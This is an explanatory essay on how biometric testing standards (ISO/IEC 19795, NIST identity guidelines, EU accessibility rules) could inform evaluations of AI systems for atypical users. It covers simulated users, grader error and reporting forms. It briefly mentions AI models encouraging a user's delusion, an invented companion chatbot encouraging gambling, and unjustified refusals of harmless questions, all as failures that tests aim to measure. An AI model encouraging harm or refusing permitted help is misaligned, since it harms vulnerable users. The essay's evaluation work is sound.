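All three models date from 2024, and later ones have more medical knowledge. Whether they serve the public better depends on other things, such as whether they prompt people for symptoms they forgot to mention. A higher score on written cases doesn't show this, so each new generation of models needs its own test with people. The participants were also healthy people playing a part. Someone in real pain may describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it at all.

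### Simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so evaluators often have a language model play the user. Anthropic does this in the behavioural audit it runs on its models, and Transluce did it in its test of conversations with people in crisis.

The counterpart in biometric testing is the synthetic sample, such as a computer-generated face or fingerprint. ISO/IEC allow synthetic samples if testers report and justify their use, describe how they made them and what they assumed, and give the results separately from those for real samples. If a result mixes the two, testers must give details of the mixture. Without those details, many easy simulated sessions could hide a high failure rate with real people.

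ISO/IEC see one real advantage in synthetic samples, which is that a tester can change one feature and keep everything else the same. Williams and colleagues did this with simulated users, changing only a user's favourite colour. But the results may not hold for real people. ISO/IEC also warn of bias when the tested system models images in a similar way to the software that made them. Tests of language models could have the same problem, because a simulated user built on a model from the same family may phrase requests in just the way the tested model handles easily.

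Bean and colleagues tried replacing their participants with simulated patients, but the simulations did not predict the failures seen with people. A model playing a patient can read the whole case and report every symptom in a clear order, which the real participants often failed to do.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri et al., 2026) compared simulated and real users on a customer service test. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked an AI agent to carry out tasks for an online shop, and language models played customers with the same tasks. Changing which model played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, so an evaluator's choice of model could make the same agent look better or worse. The agent succeeded less often with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and more often on moderately difficult ones.

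The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of standard American English, and the gap was wider among older people. Simulated users were also the least accurate substitutes for speakers of AAVE and Indian English. This is a serious problem for using simulation to cover atypical users, because simulation works worst for the groups in which real volunteers are hardest to find.

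An evaluator can still use simulated users to search for failures. If a model encourages a simulated user's delusion, the failure is worth investigating, and a later test with people can show how common it is. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence about how the model will behave with real users. Even a few real users from each group would show whether the simulation is roughly right for that group. It is better to use their results for this check than to add them to the simulated total.

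### When there is no single right answer

The most important difference between the fields is that a biometric tester knows whether two fingerprints came from the same person, while a chatbot's answer may have no single correct version. This difference is smaller than it seems, and some of the lessons from biometric testing still carry over.

Biometric labels contain mistakes because volunteers present the wrong finger and staff mistype numbers. Suppose a test has 10,000 pairs of samples labelled as coming from the same person, but 100 of them come from two people. An algorithm that made no errors would reject those 100 and get a false non-match rate of 1%. ISO/IEC warn that mistakes in collecting the data can easily cause more errors than the system itself.

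Many AI tasks also have an outcome that a tester can check. The tester can run a program's tests, look in the shop's database to see whether the agent refunded the right order, or have a careful listener correct a transcript. In the medical study, doctors had agreed on the level of care in advance. Testers can check outcomes in a study with people because they set the task, so they know what the user is trying to do even when the request is garbled. If they had only the request, they would have to guess.

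Other tasks have no such check. Two good counsellors could respond differently to the same message from a grieving person, and feedback on an essay is partly a matter of taste. The evaluator depends on graders for these tasks, and the objection that their scores are not ground truth is correct. Even the clinicians who graded OpenAI's mental health conversations often disagreed with one another.

For atypical users, the bigger worry is that graders make different errors on different people's conversations. In African American Vernacular English, "I been paid that bill", with stress on "been", means that the speaker paid it long ago. A model that misses this may explain how to pay in instalments. If the grader is a language model that also misreads the sentence this way, it will mark the answer as correct.

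Write *F* for the true failure rate, *d* for the share of bad answers that the grader catches, and *e* for the share of good answers that it wrongly fails. The measured failure rate is then

measured rate = F × d + (1 − F) × e

Here are three invented cases:

| | True failure rate | Bad answers caught | Good answers wrongly failed | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 10% | 90% | 5% | 13.5% |
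| Dialect, grader shares the model's misreadings | 30% | 40% | 2% | 13.4% |
| Dialect, grader marks unfamiliar conversations down | 10% | 70% | 15% | 20.5% |

The grader that misreads conversations in the same way as the model hides a 20-point gap, and the grader that marks down unfamiliar conversations shows a 7-point gap where none exists. Testing more conversations would not fix either error, because both come from the grading.

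Telling the grader what the user was trying to do should remove many of the misreadings. The evaluator can also ask speakers of the dialect to grade a sample of the answers, use their verdicts to estimate *d* and *e*, and work backwards:

F = (measured rate − e) / (d − e)

For the grader that shares the misreadings, this gives (0.134 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02), which is the true failure rate of 30%. When the grader is poor, a small error in estimating the share of bad answers it catches can change the result a lot. If it had caught 30% of the bad answers in the sample instead of 40%, the corrected failure rate would have been 41%. With a grader that weak, it is better to have speakers of the dialect grade all the answers from their group, which is practical because the group is small.

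## What a test report should disclose and what happens to people the system fails

If dialect speakers grade one group's answers and a language model grades everyone else's, readers need to know that before they compare the two failure rates. Biometric testers have a written list of the details they should disclose, including ones like this.

### What biometric testers have to report

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC standard divides the contents of a test report into mandatory and optional items. The table lists the main mandatory items, with a suggested counterpart for AI evaluations in the last column.

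| Item | Biometric test | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| System | Algorithms, sensors, user interface | Model version, instructions, filters, tools |
| Test crew | Demographics, how testers assembled the crew, whom they excluded, how closely it mirrors the target population, how much training it had | The same for users, or who wrote the questions and which ones the tester removed |
| Size | People, visits, and transactions per person at each visit | People or scenarios, and conversations from each |
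| Thresholds | Those used in the test, and those recommended for real use if different | Filter settings, confidence thresholds, marking rules |
| Exclusions | Abnormal cases left out of the analysis | The same |
| Early failures | Failure-to-enrol and failure-to-acquire rates, or a statement that they are unknown | Access and input failure rates, or the same statement |
| Errors | False match and false non-match rates at each threshold tested | Missed harm and over-refusal at the same settings |

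The entry on the test crew is probably the most useful for atypical users. "We tested 500 volunteers" could describe 500 office workers who use the product every day. The UK Passport Service described its three samples separately, so readers can still see, 20 years later, that only one was meant to match the national population.

The option of writing "unknown" is also worth copying. Writing it takes no effort and warns readers that the error rate may leave people out. But a tester could also write "unknown" about something easy to measure, so testers using an AI version should be asked for the reason.

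ISO/IEC require testers to estimate the uncertainty in their results, but not to publish the estimate. Testers also don't have to publish generalised error rates, which count people who never enrolled. Leaving out the uncertainty is more serious, because a reader can often work out a generalised rate from the mandatory rates, but can't work out the uncertainty without knowing how much results varied from person to person. AI evaluators should make publishing both mandatory.

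### Rules for dropping data

Suppose a chatbot fails in 50 of 1,000 test sessions. The evaluator reads the 50 failures, decides that the user was confusing in 20 of them, and removes those 20. The failure rate drops from 5% to 3.1%. But the evaluator never read the successful sessions, and users may have been just as confusing in 40% of them. Removing those too would leave 30 failures in 600 sessions, which is still 5%.

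ISO/IEC rules let testers discard samples only under formal criteria set beforehand, such as a captured fingerprint area below 0.25 cm². Testers must report both the criteria and the number of samples discarded, and the reason for discarding data must not depend on the comparison score. They must also keep every attempt, including failures to acquire. Some vendors' software saves an attempt only if it matches, which would make the false non-match rate look far too low.

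A few of the more specific rules are just as relevant to AI:

- If volunteers seem to have misused the system on purpose, testers may not remove their data without outside confirmation. An AI evaluator who deletes "nonsense" messages could easily be deleting people with aphasia.
- If someone presents the wrong finger, testers should remove the sample but must keep a record of it.
- Testers may not loosen the threshold step by step until a person matches and then stop. The AI equivalent would be to relax the marking rule until an answer passes.
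- When testers correct a mistake, their records should show the original value as well as the corrected one.

Testers must also document anything unusual that happens during data collection. The standard gives the example of KING, a collection of speech recordings. About halfway through the recording, someone took the equipment apart, for a reason now forgotten, and later reassembled it from the original wiring diagram. The sound was slightly different from then on, which complicated every later analysis. An AI provider that updates a model during a test creates the same problem, and the change is harder to notice because there is no equipment to see.

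Part 10 of the ISO/IEC standard, on demographic groups, goes further by requiring testers to write a plan before the test. The plan must name the groups, the measures, the size of gap that would matter and the sample size needed to detect it. If someone else has a copy of the plan, the tester can't switch to a more flattering comparison afterwards without the change being detectable.

### Two AI evaluations held against the list

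Two evaluations described earlier give an idea of how AI developers' reports compare: OpenAI's 2025 test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic's 2026 behavioural audit of its models.

| Item | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 1,000 conversations | About 1,150 scenarios and 2,300 sessions for each model |
| Source of the cases | Difficult cases, chosen because they were likely to go wrong | Handwritten scenarios, with a model playing the user |
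| Marking | Against clinicians' views of a good response, with clinicians agreeing 71–77% of the time | A judge model, on roughly 30 dimensions |
| Stated limits | Estimates for real traffic may change as methods improve | Some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of sessions |
| Access and input failures | The design can't measure them | The design can't measure them |

Both developers disclose a good deal, including disagreement among clinicians, which many evaluators would be tempted to leave out. The biometric list would add most in the last row. Both tests start once a message has reached the model, so that row should say "unknown" for both. Biometric companies don't always do better. The failure-to-enrol rate was missing from iProov's certificate.

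A fairly complete report can also leave out the number a reader most wants. OpenAI, for example, estimated how far undesired responses fell but did not give the starting rate.

### How often agent benchmarks report fairness

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked at a much larger number of AI tests. They asked whether benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, give public bodies the information they need. To meet their criteria, a benchmark had to use realistic tasks that depend on one another, cover work that public bodies do, and report both cost and fairness. Any comparison between groups of people could count as reporting fairness, such as a comparison of an agent's performance in 11 languages.

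A survey of more than 1,300 papers used a language model to label them and checked the model's labels against human labels on a sample of 54. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 1.9% of papers reported fairness and 20.7% reported cost. One paper reported both, and 77.6% reported neither.

The fairness figure is somewhat uncertain because the human labellers often disagreed about what counts. Their agreement was 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even if the true share were three times this figure, it would be below 6%.

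Most of the papers that reported fairness were solely about fairness. Rystrøm and colleagues found only two that included it in a benchmark with another main purpose. A developer who runs the usual benchmarks for coding or office work will therefore learn almost nothing about how well a system works for different groups without finding a separate test. Adding a few lines of results by group to every ordinary test report would do more to fix this than another specialised benchmark.

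Rystrøm and colleagues also point out that fairness can mean different things. It might mean equal performance across groups when a system sorts job applications, while in medical diagnosis it may be more important that the system performs well enough for every group. A report should state which definition the tester used, because a system can meet one and fail the other.

### When the law requires results by group

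In the United States, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for identity proofing, in which a service checks that a new applicant is a real person and is who they claim to be. NIST publishes the guidelines, mainly for federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them. Companies that use biometrics must have independent bodies test their algorithms periodically, follow both parts of the ISO/IEC standard, and make the results public. They must also assess performance in conditions close to real use, including on the devices people are likely to have.

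The guidelines also limit the gaps between groups, which ISO/IEC chose not to do. No demographic group's error rate may be more than 25% higher than the whole population's. If 0.6% of all genuine applicants' comparisons fail, the rate for any group can be at most 0.75%. The groups must cover sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and the company can't use a different threshold for each group.

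A limit this tight needs a large test. If a group's true rate is 0.6% and the tester makes 1,000 independent comparisons, there is about a one in four chance of eight or more errors, which would put the group over the limit by bad luck alone. With 10,000 comparisons, the chance of going over the limit by bad luck is below 3%.

The limit applies only to matching errors, so a company could meet it even if its camera failed to photograph many people with darker skin. The company may publish a summary that covers only the measures with limits, so the summary can leave out failure to enrol. The list of required groups also omits disability.

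The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets no numerical limit, but it requires some disclosure. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to include instructions that describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant for. The technical documentation must also give the system's accuracy for those groups. The high-risk category includes systems used for recruitment and decisions about public benefits, but not biometric systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a fingerprint lock, or most everyday uses of a chatbot.

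The phrase "where appropriate" gives providers a lot of discretion. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

### Exception handling

Disclosure doesn't help someone the machine has just rejected. Exception handling is the alternative an operator offers to people the system fails, such as a staffed desk beside the passport gates. According to StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC TR 29194:2015*, buyers of biometric systems often ask for exception handling in their contracts. Part 10, now marked for revision, has a separate clause on how to report it.

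NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4*, by Temoshok and colleagues, requires identity services to document how they deal with errors and exceptions, whether the cause is a missing document, a technical fault or a user who can't take a clear photo. Services must handle exceptions but have flexibility in how they do it. The guidelines recommend, but don't require, two kinds of help. A trusted referee is a trained person who can approve an applicant when the usual process fails. An applicant reference is somebody who knows the applicant and vouches for them.

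A service that uses trusted referees must tell the public about them, and must record why each applicant needed one and what the referee decided. AI companies could learn a lot from records like these, because counting the applicants who reach a referee, by reason, gives a running estimate of how many people the automated process fails. The estimate will be too low, because some people give up before they reach a referee.

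NIST's rules are stricter for signing in to an existing account, where services must always offer a non-biometric alternative. This is easier to provide at sign-in because the service has already established who the person is, so a PIN or a security key is enough. A new applicant who can't use the camera may need a member of staff to verify their identity.

Before the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling, some acid attack survivors in India could not pass a bank's blink check. A person on a video call could have seen that they were alive without asking them to blink.

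### Whether a second biometric is enough

European rules differ on what counts as an alternative. ETSI's *Incomplete requirement for EAA "alternative to biometrics"* quotes a February 2025 draft of clause 5.3 of EN 301 549, the European standard for accessible digital products. Under the draft, a product may not rely on one particular biological characteristic as the only way to identify a user, but the alternative can be another biometric, preferably a dissimilar one. The European Accessibility Act, which the standard is supposed to support, requires a non-biometric alternative, so a phone that offered only fingerprint and face recognition would meet the draft clause but violate the Act.

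In the UK passport trial, 23% of disabled participants failed at either enrolment or verification with fingerprints, and 53% with face recognition. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, a product that accepted either biometric would have turned away 0.23 × 0.53, or about 12%, of them. If everyone who failed with fingerprints also failed with face recognition, it would have turned away 23%. The equipment dates from 2004 and the lighting was bad, so a modern product should do far better. However, someone whose tremor makes it hard to hold a finger still may also find it hard to hold their head still, and a PIN would help that person more than a second biometric.

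The next version's draft still had the problem. In March, accessibility specialists at W3C's *Workshop 5.3 Biometrics in the EN 301 549 standard* (2026) noted that the draft's wording could allow two biometrics, and asked for clarification. ETSI published the new version, V4.1.1, in September, according to the National Disability Authority (2026). The European Commission will next check the standard against the law, according to the European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*. If the standard passes, products that meet it will count as complying with the Accessibility Act.

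The point at which users can reach the alternative also matters. a11ybot's *EN 301 549 5.3*, an explainer on the clause, argues that a PIN offered only after three failed fingerprint attempts is a poor alternative for someone with no fingerprints. It adds that letting people sign in with a PIN doesn't remove the barrier if they must give a fingerprint to create the account.

### What a fallback means for an AI assistant

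An AI assistant could hand a user over to a person, offer another channel such as typing, or state plainly that it can't help. These work only if the assistant detects that it has failed or the user knows how to ask.

The hypothetical voice assistant from the section on missing cases shows how much depends on noticing the system's failures. Suppose it now passes refusals and unusable recordings to a member of staff, who solves 90% of them, but nobody catches its wrong answers.

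| Failure rate after the fallback | Impaired speech | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 42% | 12% |
| Assistant notices every unusable recording | 9% | 6% |
| Assistant notices half of them | 22% | 7% |

A good fallback nearly closes the gap, even though it doesn't improve the assistant itself. But if the assistant mistakes half of the garbled recordings for real requests, much of the gap remains. A button for reaching a person should therefore be available from the start, not only after the assistant detects a problem.

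The fallback also makes users wait. With full detection, 37% of sessions with impaired speech go to staff, compared with 7% of the others. If the wait is 15 minutes, the average delay per session is 5.6 minutes for users with impaired speech and 1.0 minute for the others. Testers should therefore report the delay as well as the failure rates before and after the fallback. Part 10 already covers differences between groups in response and processing time.

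Offering another input channel costs less than providing a person to help, but the channel has to suit the user. Typing is a good fallback for someone with a stammer, but a bad one for someone whose stroke affected both speech and hands. At a minimum, an assistant should tell users plainly when it fails, for example by saying "I couldn't understand that recording". They can then look for help elsewhere, which they won't do if they get a confident answer to a question they never asked. Such a message isn't enough for someone in danger, or for someone who has a legal right to the service and can't get it elsewhere.

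Fallbacks need their own tests because they can fail too, as the alerts to parents in ChatGPT's teen safeguards did. People can also abuse them. If a chatbot gave fuller answers about overdoses to anyone who claimed to be a nurse, people who weren't nurses would soon claim to be. Identity services have the same problem with forged documents and coerced applicants, and Temoshok and colleagues keep the fallback but require training for referees.

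### A one-page reporting form

The form below combines the ISO/IEC list with the additions suggested so far, and is filled in for two invented tests. The first column of answers is for a capability test of a council's phone assistant for housing benefit questions. The second is for an alignment test that checks whether a companion chatbot encourages users to gamble. Ranges are 95% intervals.

| Item | Capability test | Alignment test |
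|---|---|---|
| System | Phone assistant, version of 3 November, normal settings | Chatbot with memory, version of 10 November, normal filters |
| Target population | 200,000 adults in the city | All adult users |
| Group named in advance | People whose speech a stroke has impaired (0.5%) | Users who trust the chatbot uncritically (share unknown) |
| Test users | 309 from the group, through two clinics and a support group; 403 others, invited at random | 520 simulated users from the group and 520 others; no real people |
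| Declined to take part | 150 of 459 in the group; 597 of 1,000 others | Not applicable |
| Dropped under rules set in advance | Calls that the network cut off: 9 in the group, 3 others | Conversations in which the simulated user broke character: 20 in each group |
| Access and input failures | 81 of 300 in the group; 8 of 400 others | Unknown, because simulated users always get in |
| Unjustified refusals | 9 in the group; 4 others | 12 of 400 harmless questions about gambling, in a separate test |
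| Wrong or harmful answers | 30 in the group; 20 others | 45 of 500 conversations in the group; 5 of 500 others |
| Failure rate, named group | 40% (35% to 46%) | 9% (7% to 12%) |
| Failure rate, others | 8% (6% to 11%) | 1% (0.3% to 2.3%) |
| Population average | 8.2% | Unknown; 1.2% if the group is 2% of users |
| Grading | Benefits advisers who knew each caller's task | Two psychologists; 6 disagreements, all in the named group, counted as failures |
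| Repeated failures of the same person | Unknown, because each person made one call | Unknown, because each simulated user had one conversation |
| Fallback | Callers can press 0 for staff | Link to a gambling helpline |
| Failure rate after fallback | 12% in the group; 2% others | Unknown |

A councillor who saw only the average failure rate of 8.2% would probably approve the phone assistant. The form shows that it fails 40% of stroke survivors with impaired speech, and that 81 of the 120 failures in that group happened before the model received a usable question. A more knowledgeable model would therefore help few of these callers, and better speech recognition or a more prominent way to reach staff would help far more.

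The network cut off 9 of the 309 stroke survivors but only 3 of the 403 others, about four times the rate. Perhaps the line disconnects after a long silence. If so, these calls are system failures and should not have been excluded from the results. Including them would raise the stroke survivors' failure rate only to 42%, but the council would have found a fault it could fix. If the tester had reported only a total of 12 dropped calls, readers could not have seen the difference between the groups.

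The alignment test has more unknowns. It shows that the chatbot treats the two kinds of simulated user differently, which is a good reason to investigate. It can't show how many real people the chatbot encourages to gamble, because nobody knows how many users belong to the group or whether they write like the simulated ones. A developer who wrote "harmful in 1.2% of conversations" in a press release would hide both unknowns.

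### Cost, tuning and false assurance

Filling in the form takes little time, because a competent tester already knows most of the answers and can write "unknown" for the rest. Recruiting people costs money. At £50 each, the 712 callers would cost £35,600 before staff time. That is reasonable for a service that a city's residents can't easily avoid, but it could stop a small charity from testing its chatbot at all. It would make sense to expect the form from everyone, and to require recruitment only where people depend on the system for things such as benefits, medical care or a bank account.

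A more difficult objection is that developers will tune their systems to the listed groups. If a law names sex, age and skin tone, companies will work on those three, and people with facial differences may wait a long time. Real improvements for the listed groups are still good, but tuning does harm when developers train on the test cases or take effort away from everyone who isn't on the list. Testers can reduce this harm by using new cases each time and keeping some groups secret until the test is over. They can also publish the spread of per-user failure rates, which is harder to tune for because it doesn't depend on a list of groups.

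Readers can also mistake a completed form for a pass, especially when the form is copied from another field, because people may fill in the boxes without knowing what they are for. A company can follow the ISO/IEC standard perfectly and still report a terrible result. A buyer who sees only the words "tested to ISO/IEC 19795" learns that somebody measured the errors properly, but not how large they were.

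Rystrøm and colleagues advise public bodies to treat missing information as a limit on where a benchmark applies, not as reassurance. A buyer can apply this advice to every "unknown" on the form. The council could decide before the test that no named group may have a failure rate above 10% after the fallback, and that an "unknown" in that row counts as a fail. The phone assistant, with a failure rate of 12%, would then go back to its developer, and the gambling test would have to include the helpline.
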